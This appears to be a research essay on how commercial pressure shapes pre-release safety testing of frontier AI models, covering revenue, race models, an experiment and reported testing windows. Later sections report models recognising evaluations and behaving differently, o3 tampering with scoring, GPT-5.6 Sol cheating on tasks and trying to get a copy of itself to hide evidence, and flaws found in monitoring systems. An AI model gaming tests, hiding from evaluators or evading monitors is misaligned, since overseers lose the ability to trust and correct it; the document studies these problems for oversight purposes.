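Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again after Opus 5.5. Head Topics' *Anthropic Launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 AI Models* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October, to about $81 billion. That is a 14% increase, which would compound to 48% over three months, barely faster than growth in the third quarter. Run-rates and quarterly revenue aren't quite comparable, but these figures show little sign of a surge.

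The evidence therefore better supports a weaker form of the second premise, that companies lose business if they fall behind on quality or price. It is much less clear whether they need a new model every two months to avoid that, and the main evidence that they do is what Anthropic told investors.

### How freely customers move

One reply is that businesses pay for a model that works reliably with their own software, rather than the one that ranks highest on a leaderboard. They also have to retest that software before they change supplier. If most revenue comes from such customers, an AI company could test a model for a few more weeks and lose very few of them.

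PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, offered some support for this before Anthropic made its accounts public. It estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, and possibly as much as 170%. This measure compares a group of customers' current spending with what they spent a year ago, counting those who left as zero. At 140%, increased spending by the customers who stayed more than made up for the loss of those who left.

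But Anthropic has grown too fast for old customers to matter much. Its revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion a year later. At PitchBook's estimate of 140% retention, the customers behind the $1.4 billion would have supplied only about $2 billion of the $17 billion. The other $15 billion would have come from customers who arrived during the year and had presumably compared Claude with its rivals recently. If the estimate was far too low and old customers supplied much more of the growth, they must have increased their spending enormously in one year, which doesn't suggest fixed habits either.

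Customers who want to leave usually can. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst called the company's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, according to Reuters' reading of the draft prospectus, so it could lose a lot of business at once. Slow switching probably protects a company during a delay of a few weeks, but less so over several months, when customers have time to test a rival's model and move.

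### What a company loses by waiting

The most obvious cost of holding back a finished model for another week is lost sales. The old model stays on sale, so the company loses only the extra amount customers would have spent on the new one, which may be almost nothing for a minor update.

A delay costs more when customers switch to a rival, because the company also loses what they would have spent after the delay. It can lose new customers too. A business choosing its first coding agent during the delay may pick a rival's and keep it for years, and the company's accounts won't show the loss because the business was never a customer.

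Anthropic must pay for about 80% of its compute commitments whether or not it uses the capacity, so delaying a model doesn't add to that bill. A delay wastes contracted compute only if chips sit idle, and in 2026 Anthropic had too few chips. In a slump, the contracts would put the company under much more pressure to release, because a popular new model might be the only way to fill data centres it was already paying for.

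Finally, a delay can slow research. If staff can use the new model during testing, the company loses only customer feedback. If they can't, it also loses the model's help in building the next one, which may delay later models too. Testing also takes up chips and skilled people that the company could use for development. Anthropic warned in the public version of its prospectus that its safety work could make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that take fewer precautions, Yeni Şafak reported.

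Anthropic's growth in October gives a rough idea of how large these costs are together. Its annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in 31 days, or about $320 million each day. If one new model had caused all of this growth and Anthropic had released it a day later, its sales would have run a day behind, bringing in about $0.9 million less on every following day. The delay would have cost about $43 million if Anthropic's next model closed the gap after seven weeks, or $320 million if the gap lasted a year.

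Both results are probably too high for an ordinary release, because no single model causes all of a company's growth and serving customers also costs money. They suggest that a day's delay to an important model costs a company of Anthropic's size millions or tens of millions of dollars, and perhaps more if customers leave for good.

### A simple model of when to stop testing

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A company has a new model with one serious flaw. The chance that testers still haven't found the flaw after *T* days is

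$$\exp(-kT),$$

where *k* measures how good the tests are. With *k* = 0.05, testers have about a 5% chance each day of finding a flaw that they have missed so far. If they find it, the company fixes it at no cost. If they don't, it does harm worth *L* dollars after release, and the company bears a share *s* of that harm through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. Each day of testing delays the release and costs the company *c* dollars. Its total expected cost is

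$$cT + sL\exp(-kT).$$

The company should keep testing as long as another day reduces its expected share of the harm by more than *c*. It should stop when the two are equal, which happens at

$$T = \frac{\ln(ksL/c)}{k}.$$

In every row of the table, the company's share of the harm, *sL*, is $2 billion.

| Case | *k* per day | *c* per day | Best window for the company | Chance the flaw stays unfound |
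|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.05 | $10 million | 46 days | 10% |
| Costlier delay | 0.05 | $20 million | 32 days | 20% |
| Better tests | 0.1 | $10 million | 30 days | 5% |
| Very weak tests | 0.006 | $10 million | 30 days | 83% |

When delay becomes twice as costly, the company tests for two weeks less and is twice as likely to miss the flaw. Critics of commercial pressure worry about this effect. But when the tests become twice as good instead, testing time falls by slightly more, and the company is only half as likely to miss the flaw. Someone who knew only that testing had fallen from 46 days to about 30 couldn't tell whether safety had become better or worse.

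In the last row, a company with very weak tests also stops after 30 days, because another day of testing would achieve so little. It misses the flaw 83% of the time, compared with 5% for a company with good tests over the same 30 days.

If delay is costly enough, the company won't test at all. In the starting case, this happens at *c* = $100 million a day, because even the first day of testing reduces the company's expected share of the harm by only about $100 million.

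The share *s* matters as much as the cost of delay. Suppose the whole harm in the starting case is $20 billion, and the company bears a tenth of it. It still stops after 46 days. If it had to bear all of the harm, it would test for 92 days and miss the flaw only 1% of the time. The difference between the two windows is

$$\frac{\ln(1/s)}{k},$$

which is 46 days here and does not contain *c*. So cheaper delay would lengthen both windows but would not close the gap between them. Only making the company pay for more of the harm, or improving the tests, would do that.

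In real testing, testers probably find the easy flaws first, so *k* would fall over time, and some flaws may take longer to fix than to find. The cost *c* also varies, and may jump if a rival is about to release a better model or drop to very little if all the rivals are waiting too. A mathematical model would need to include more than one company to capture how rivals affect *c*.

### Racing against rivals

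*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level *p* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *p* and otherwise causes a disaster.

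A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 after a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Consider *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *pe* more to it than letting someone else win. But it has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for no benefit. The gain and the loss balance at

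$$p = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at complete safety if *μ* is at least as large as *en*. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or hate losing more. They take more when *μ* is large, because skill then decides the race and skipping precautions gains them little.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with enmity at its maximum of 1.

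| What teams know | 2 teams, *μ* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 1 | 2 teams, *μ* = 3 | 5 teams, *μ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 30% | 54% |

In every column, the safest case is the one in which teams have no information about capability. A team that knows everyone's capability knows exactly how far ahead it is. It can win with complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*, but if the runner-up is close, it has to drop precautions to stay in front.

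More teams usually mean more danger, but not always. When enmity is 0.5, *μ* is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

The model fits a single race better than a market, because in the model the winner takes everything. On Epoch's index, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the companies that lost it kept selling. A company that expects another chance in two months has less reason to risk a disaster now. But the gap between the leader and the runner-up is often tiny and public, and in the model a leader takes few precautions when its lead is narrow and everyone can see it.

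Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, were more hopeful about escaping such a race. They treated it as a collective action problem, in which all the companies might prefer that everyone take more care, but none wants to do so alone. They argued that a company is more likely to take care if it trusts the others to do the same, would lose little by being careful alone, and would gain little by being the only one to cut corners. It also helps if all companies would benefit from shared caution and suffer from shared carelessness. A delay shared by every company should cost each one much less than delaying alone, because customers would have no better model to switch to.

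### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a race for money, and 340 completed the experiment. Each person played a company racing against one other. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half.

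Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in each round. If both players chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. If the players tied, they split the 100 points.

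Choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything a player had earned in the game, though only players who won or tied could have one. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds and won would face a 30% chance of losing everything.

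Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected the 90% group to choose Safe more often than the 60% group, and people who preferred riskier gambles to choose Unsafe more often. Neither prediction came true. After the first round, both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time. That difference is shaky, because 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for players' backgrounds and attitudes to risk.

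The game's rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays Safe, a player who does the same ties and gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins by half a step and gets 110.4 points, while running only one-ninth of the maximum risk. Even in the group with a 90% maximum risk, that is a 10% chance of losing everything, so the expected score is about 99 points. Choosing Unsafe once therefore gives a much higher expected score than always playing Safe at every level of risk, because finishing even slightly ahead wins the prize.

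In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that players tended to match their opponents. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The effect was weaker, and just short of statistical significance, in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own starting tendency.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated chance of choosing it again was slightly higher for those in front.

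Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition added to the risks people took. A setback harmed only the player who had it, which corresponds to *s* = 1 in the testing model above, yet players still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

### When caution can survive

Han and other colleagues had already published evolutionary models of AI races, which don't assume that developers work out the best strategy. Developers in these models copy others who are doing well. Fernández Domingos and Han built a small model of this kind for their experiment. A developer using strategy B compares its payoff with that of a developer using strategy A, and switches to A with probability

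$$\frac{1}{1+\exp[-\beta(f_A-f_B)]},$$

where the *f* terms are the two payoffs and *β* is how strongly success attracts imitators. With *β* near zero, the choice is close to a coin toss. Developers sometimes also switch at random.

The model has four strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, start Safe and then copy the opponent's last move, or start Unsafe and then copy. Earlier race models often left out the strategy of starting Unsafe and then copying, but Fernández Domingos and Han included it because many participants had behaved that way.

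When imitation is strong, the most successful strategy is to always choose Unsafe if the maximum risk is 10%, to start Unsafe and then copy the other developer if it is 60%, and to start Safe and then copy if it is 90%. Two developers who both start Safe and then copy will never choose Unsafe. However, the version that best matched the experiment has weak imitation and frequent random switching, so its strategies are much more mixed. The match is modest evidence at best that the participants followed these particular strategies.

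Copying rivals' caution can keep a race safe only if developers can see whether their rivals are being careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their rivals' capabilities. AI companies know a lot about each other's capabilities, because customers and institutes like Epoch compare the models as soon as they come out. They know much less about each other's precautions before a release, when they could still respond to a rival's caution by testing for longer themselves.

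## What testing involves and what more time finds

In the previous section's mathematical model, testers had the same chance of finding a flaw every day. In practice, testing consists of several different jobs, and only some of them finish sooner if a company adds people or computers. Cutting two weeks of testing might therefore make almost no difference, or it might remove the work most likely to find a serious problem.

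### From late training to release

The jobs overlap, and a company can start many of them on checkpoints while it is still training the model.

Developers rely heavily on automated capability tests, in which software gives the model a large set of questions or tasks and grades the results. OpenAI, for example, used four thousand factual questions to measure how often its o3 and o4-mini models made things up. For dangerous capabilities, a company compares the results with thresholds in its safety framework, its own rules on which risks require which precautions. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, and concluded that it did not reach the "High" level in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement. More computers make automated testing much faster, because they can run thousands of questions at once. They help less with long tasks, in which the model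 has to finish each step before it starts the next.

A low score may mean only that the testers used the model badly, so they try to get its best performance by rewriting prompts, giving it tools and building a scaffold, which is software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and try again after a mistake. They may also test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. A bigger team can try several approaches at once, but doubling the team won't halve the time, because testers often choose the next attempt by studying why the last one failed.

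In expert red-teaming, specialists such as biologists and security researchers try to get dangerous help from the model. Adding specialists speeds this up, since a virologist and a hacker look for different dangers. Human trials are harder to speed up. To learn whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, researchers have to recruit volunteers, give the model to only some of them, and wait while everyone does the work. Extra staff can supervise more volunteers, but the work still has to wait for cells to grow.

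Developers also run behaviour and alignment tests, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Anthropic investigated Claude Opus 4.5 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), ability to commit sabotage and awareness of being tested, among other things. Automation helps because a second model can do the grading. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a model to check 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for refusals and sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* describes this check as "lightweight". A model can read transcripts far faster than people can, but people still have to investigate anything odd it finds.

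Meanwhile, engineers build safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and try to defeat them with prompts known as jailbreaks. When a jailbreak works, they have to fix the weakness, repeat the tests, and check that the fix hasn't made the model refuse harmless requests. Automation can shorten each round, but the rounds still have to happen one after another. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had spent "multiple weeks" finding weaknesses and hardening its system. It tested the model with both human red-teamers and large-scale automation.

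Outside organisations test some models too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says their role includes checking the company's safety claims and protecting against blind spots. They can work alongside the company's own testers, but first they need contracts, accounts and instructions for running the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that common standards and a dedicated contact at the company could reduce this preparation.

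Staff can write much of the system card while tests are still running, and more writers can finish it sooner. But outside evaluators may need the company's permission to publish their findings. METR (2026) had to get approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information.

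Finally, the company has to decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and decides whether the model has reached a threshold. The meeting can be short, but it has to wait for the results, and if the decision is negative, engineers have to fix the model and test it again. A company can also begin with a restricted release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, 2026, at the US government's request. The model became generally available on July 9, according to Forkast, so OpenAI had 13 more days to find problems before most customers could use it.

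A company can save time at several of these steps if it has already tested a similar model. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. If that comparison is sound, a shorter test of Opus 5 would have missed little.

### Four meanings of testing time

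A company that says it tested a model for a month may mean that a month passed on the calendar, that its staff put in a month's work, that outsiders had access for a month, or that testers had the final version for a month. These can differ a lot. Ten people do more hours of work in a week than two do in a month, and all of those hours may be spent on a different version from the one customers get.

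Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, had received an early checkpoint on January 24 and another on January 26, according to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Apollo therefore had at most 12 days before the launch, including eight full working days. Anthropic didn't say that either checkpoint was the final version, so Apollo may not have tested the model that went on sale. In the passage, Anthropic calls the testing preliminary but doesn't state how many hours Apollo worked.

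Anthropic's own staff ran dangerous-capability tests on the final version, as well as on two partly trained versions and a helpful-only version. Some outside work came only after the launch. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, but the earliest version of the report it reviewed was dated February 11, and it published its review on March 12, five weeks after the release. The outside testing of this model could therefore be described as lasting 12 days, eight working days or several weeks, but none of these figures is enough to establish whether any outsider tested the final version before customers got it.

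Testing an early checkpoint gives evaluators more days with a model that may still change. When the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its testing time, the company defended its use of automated tools and "near final" models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Early testing can be reasonable if evaluators use the checkpoint to build and debug their tests, then repeat the important ones on the final version. If they never get the final version, they have to trust the company that nothing important changed.

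### What evaluators find with more time

Charnock and colleagues reviewed published evaluation reports, standards and research to work out what outside evaluators can do with different amounts of time. They concluded that with one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have to rely on basic prompting and existing tests. Evaluators usually lack the time to design tests for the particular model, build a scaffold for it or repeat a test that failed. The paper therefore recommends at least 20 business days, or four weeks, the same figure as in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

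This minimum applies to all three levels of access that Charnock and colleagues propose. At the lowest level, which they consider suitable for minor updates and low-risk models, evaluators can question the model and read its reasoning. At the second, for models much more capable than their predecessors, evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. At the highest, they can inspect and alter the model's internal calculations. Evaluators would need more than 20 business days for this, because the methods are more experimental and there is more material to study.

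The recommendation is easier to defend as a judgement about how evaluators work than as a measurement, because Charnock and colleagues don't count how many flaws testers found in the first week and how many in the fourth. They also assume a fixed number of evaluators, so more days always mean more hours of work. Doubling the team may halve the time needed to run tests that already work, but it would help less with debugging a broken test, which mostly means waiting for each attempt to finish.

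Some flaws take many attempts to find simply because they are rare. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, testers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. That is easy with short conversations, but if each run takes eight hours, the testing would take 1,000 days one run at a time, or ten days with 100 copies of the model working at once. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million runs, testers need about three million runs, and customers will probably see it first. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with enough access to see how likely the model was to choose each possible next word can get reliable results from fewer runs, which partly makes up for a short testing period.

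The best-known example of a late discovery comes from GPT-4, which some testers had for up to six months before its release. A person familiar with the work told the Financial Times that testers found dangerous capabilities two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

If testers took an average of two months to find a flaw of this kind, and had the same chance of finding it each day, they would miss it 89% of the time in one week of testing, 63% in four weeks and about 5% in six months. But this calculation rests on a single anonymous account, which omits what the capabilities were and how many people were looking for them. GPT-4's testers were also inventing many of their methods as they went. A team that starts with those methods today might find the same capabilities in days, but could take just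 as long to find something new.

Several evaluators have described how limited time or effort affected their results. In September 2024, METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview did no better than the best public model METR had tested, but couldn't confidently set an upper limit on what o1-preview could do. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote in April 2025 that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" with only simple scaffolds, and expected more elicitation to raise the model's scores. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in its short test of Opus 4.6, but believed it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR (2026) later reviewed the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 and agreed with Anthropic that catastrophe was very unlikely, but considered several supporting claims weak without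 more analysis and experiments.

Evaluators have some interest in asking for more access, and most of these statements describe what they expected to find, not what they later found. Still, they were admitting that their own results were weak, which is unflattering for an evaluator. The METR statement on o3 also suggests that rushed capability tests tend to make a model look less dangerous than it is, because testers who haven't found the best way to use a model usually underestimate it.

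Three weeks can also be enough to find serious problems if testers have the right access. In March 2026, METR reported that a member of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results from a three-week project at OpenAI, conducted with an employee of Redwood Research. These projects tested the companies' defences rather than a new model before release, but they are some evidence that testers don't always need four weeks to find problems that aren't obvious.

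The evidence supports the fifth premise for work where people have to learn from one attempt before making the next, such as elicitation and repairing safeguards. The evidence is weaker for automated tests, where a company may have saved days without losing anything.

### When tests stop working

More time helps much less if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy research institute IAPS, reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor had identified them 72% of the time and mentioned it in 11%. Testers who looked only for such mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

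A later result from Apollo is hard to interpret for the same reason. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised just as many and mentioned it less often.

Models seem to behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn described an experiment in which a model behaved covertly more often after researchers removed its reasoning about being in a test. When they inserted such reasoning from another transcript, covert behaviour fell. The effect was only partial, perhaps because models have other motives or because removing the visible words doesn't remove all of the awareness. But if a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, running the same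 test for another month only gives a more precise measurement of how it behaves in tests, which may differ from how it behaves in ordinary use.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that external evaluators need deeper access to deal with this, including to a model's internal workings. Learning to use that access takes time, so a longer testing window may still help, but only if evaluators can use the extra time to test differently.

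A test can also become too easy. GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018, lasted about a year before researchers considered it solved, and models reached human performance on its harder replacement within two years, according to TIME. Tests of long computer tasks have run into a similar problem. METR uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger collection of 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14.

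Less than five months later, METR tried these tests on GPT-5.6 Sol. It had the final version, a version without safeguards and the model's full written reasoning, so it had much better access than Apollo had to Opus 4.6. But it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended enormously on how it treated these attempts:

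| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress. A few more days might have helped METR repair some tasks, but it would need much longer to create a large set of harder tasks that a model can't cheat on. Evaluators need to do most of that work before a model arrives, and new models now arrive every couple of months.

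Some harms develop too slowly to appear in any realistic period of testing before release. For example, a teenager might become dependent on an AI companion over months of conversation. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that fixed tests before release can't detect harms like this, and that companies need to keep monitoring their models afterwards. They also argue that companies design their tests to confirm that a model is ready for launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. If so, extra weeks of testing could mostly produce more confirmation that the model is ready.

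### Risks that begin before release

A pre-release test also comes too late for some risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing before release suits products like cars, which mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. An employee could misuse the model, or the model could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers. Thieves could steal the weights even if the company had stopped using the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that a company could use its AI to build up economic and other power without outsiders noticing.

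Extending the pre-release window doesn't reduce these risks if staff are already using the model. It may even make one problem worse, because if the company hasn't announced the model, a month's delay means employees use it for another month without the public knowing it exists.

Testing carries risks because evaluators sometimes lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of their tests. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. An extra week of testing may therefore add risk if the company can't contain the model.

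METR still considers pre-release testing necessary, but it also recommends that companies predict a model's abilities before training it, test it before widespread internal use, protect its weights and monitor its behavior inside the company. Monitoring can provide evidence that is hard to get from tests. OpenAI monitored GPT-5.6 Sol's internal use and told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence.

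METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught this behaviour and reported it. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that evaluators can't rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the company's internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers share evidence about internal incidents, whether their agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up their research.

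If companies tested models before using them internally, their own researchers would have to wait for testing to finish. This would add to the pressure from the launch date, and it would give the researchers a reason to want shorter tests even if the company never sold the model.

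## How long models have been tested before release

Testers had up to six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Two years later, people testing the company's o3 model said they had only days. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, so comparing them doesn't show that safety testing collapsed. For many later models, it is hard to find any figure.

### Six months with GPT-4

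GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and went on sale about seven months later, on March 14, 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* reports that OpenAI spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". Iteration meant changing the model and its safeguards, then testing them again. OpenAI's web page for GPT-4 described the six months as time spent making the model "safer and more aligned", so the figure includes a lot of repair work as well as testing.

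Outside testing of GPT-4 went on for months. OpenAI began recruiting experts in August 2022 and eventually worked with more than 50, in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. They tested early versions of the model and later ones with some of the new safeguards. OpenAI used their findings to retrain GPT-4, and ran further rounds of attacks on the model as it added more safeguards.

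The version that customers got had much less testing of its own. The system card mentions one internal round of attacks on it, on March 10, four days before the release, though OpenAI's staff had already tested several similar versions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, did not test the final version. ARC had investigated whether earlier versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves to other computers and gather resources on their own, and found that they probably couldn't yet. The final version could handle longer text and was better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in these areas had limited the versions ARC tested. ARC called its own testing "insufficient for many reasons", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

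OpenAI said it waited the six months partly because it worried that launching GPT-4 would push other developers to hurry and lower their safety standards. Forecasters it recruited predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect. OpenAI may therefore have waited longer than it thought the tests required, which makes GPT-4 a doubtful standard for later releases.

### Days with o3

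The Financial Times published its account of OpenAI's safety testing in April 2025, shortly before o3 came out. Eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the newspaper that they had "just days" to evaluate new models, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). They said they would normally get several months. City AM reported that some had less than a week and that one current tester called the situation "reckless". The tests had also become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

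The complaints were also about which models OpenAI tested. The company had promised specialised tests for misuse, such as fine-tuning a model on custom data to see how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. In its safety report on o3-mini, for example, OpenAI described a biology result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but gave none for newer models. A former technical employee said it was bad practice to test a checkpoint and then release a later version.

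OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said there was no standard requirement for procedures such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation could explain how OpenAI did the same tests in less time, but it can't make up for tests the company hadn't run on its newer models. The claim about checkpoints may well be true of o3, but with GPT-4 the differences between versions mattered for what ARC was testing.

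However, ARC had tested GPT-4 without fine-tuning it for the task, and OpenAI had left custom fine-tuning out of the scope of its GPT-4 system card. If the newspaper's sources were right about fine-tuning, OpenAI was failing to keep a promise, but the lack of fine-tuning doesn't show that its testing had become worse since GPT-4.

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, together with a smaller model, o4-mini. OpenAI wrote in the system card that METR's work had "spanned 15 days" and used earlier checkpoints. It also gave its outside assessors the versions it intended to launch. The 15 days and the reports that testers had less than a week could both be accurate if the launch versions arrived late, or if METR had more time than other testers.

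In those 15 days METR caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. In one task the model was supposed to make software run faster, but in 5 of 24 runs it tampered with the scoring instead, for example by changing how the test measured time. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but might not have been able to tell from the model's outputs. More days of testing would have helped little, because detecting this reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning.

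### The reported windows since 2023

The table covers major models from GPT-4 to late 2026, with two rows where accounts of the same release differ. "Not established" means the length or version is unclear and doesn't imply that the company refused to disclose it.

| Model | Release date | Reported window | What the figure measures | Who reports it | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | Six months | Safety research, risk assessment and changes to the model | OpenAI | Several, including the launch version |
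| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | Up to six months | Testers' time with the model | Unnamed sources, via Windows Central | Early and later versions |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | "Little time" | Safety team's time before a reportedly rushed launch | Unnamed source, via Windows Central | Not established |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | About 10 days | METR's access | Second-hand account of METR's report | Not established |
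| o3 | April 16, 2025 | "Just days" | Time for staff and outside testers | Eight unnamed people, via Jikguard | Checkpoints, at least in some tests |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 15 days | METR's work | OpenAI | Earlier checkpoints |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | Not established | – | – | Not established |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | At most 12 days | Apollo Research's access | Anthropic | Early checkpoints |
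| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 (restricted) | Not established | – | – | Not established |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26, 2026 (restricted); July 9 (general) | "Multiple weeks" | OpenAI's search for weaknesses, and its repairs | OpenAI | Not established |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26, 2026 (restricted); July 9 (general) | Not stated | METR's evaluation | METR | Final version, and one without safeguards |
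| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 (limited at first) | Not established | – | – | Not established |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | Not established | – | – | Not established |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026 (restricted) | Not established | – | – | Not established |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | Not established | – | – | Not established |

Some outside testers since 2024 have had far less time than GPT-4's testers had. This would be true even if the individual figures were considerably wrong. If GPT-4's typical outside expert had the model for only two months, for example, that would still be about four times as long as METR spent on o3.

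The figures don't show a steady decline in testing time, though. METR had about 10 days with o1-preview in 2024 and 15 with o3 in 2025, and Apollo had at most 12 with Opus 4.6 in 2026. If testing time had kept shrinking at close to the rate between GPT-4 and o1-preview, Apollo would have had less than a day. But three figures are too few to prove that testing time stayed the same, especially as they involve two evaluators and two developers. They also don't show that METR's position improved between o1-preview and o3, since METR still described its time with o3 as relatively short, according to TechCrunch.

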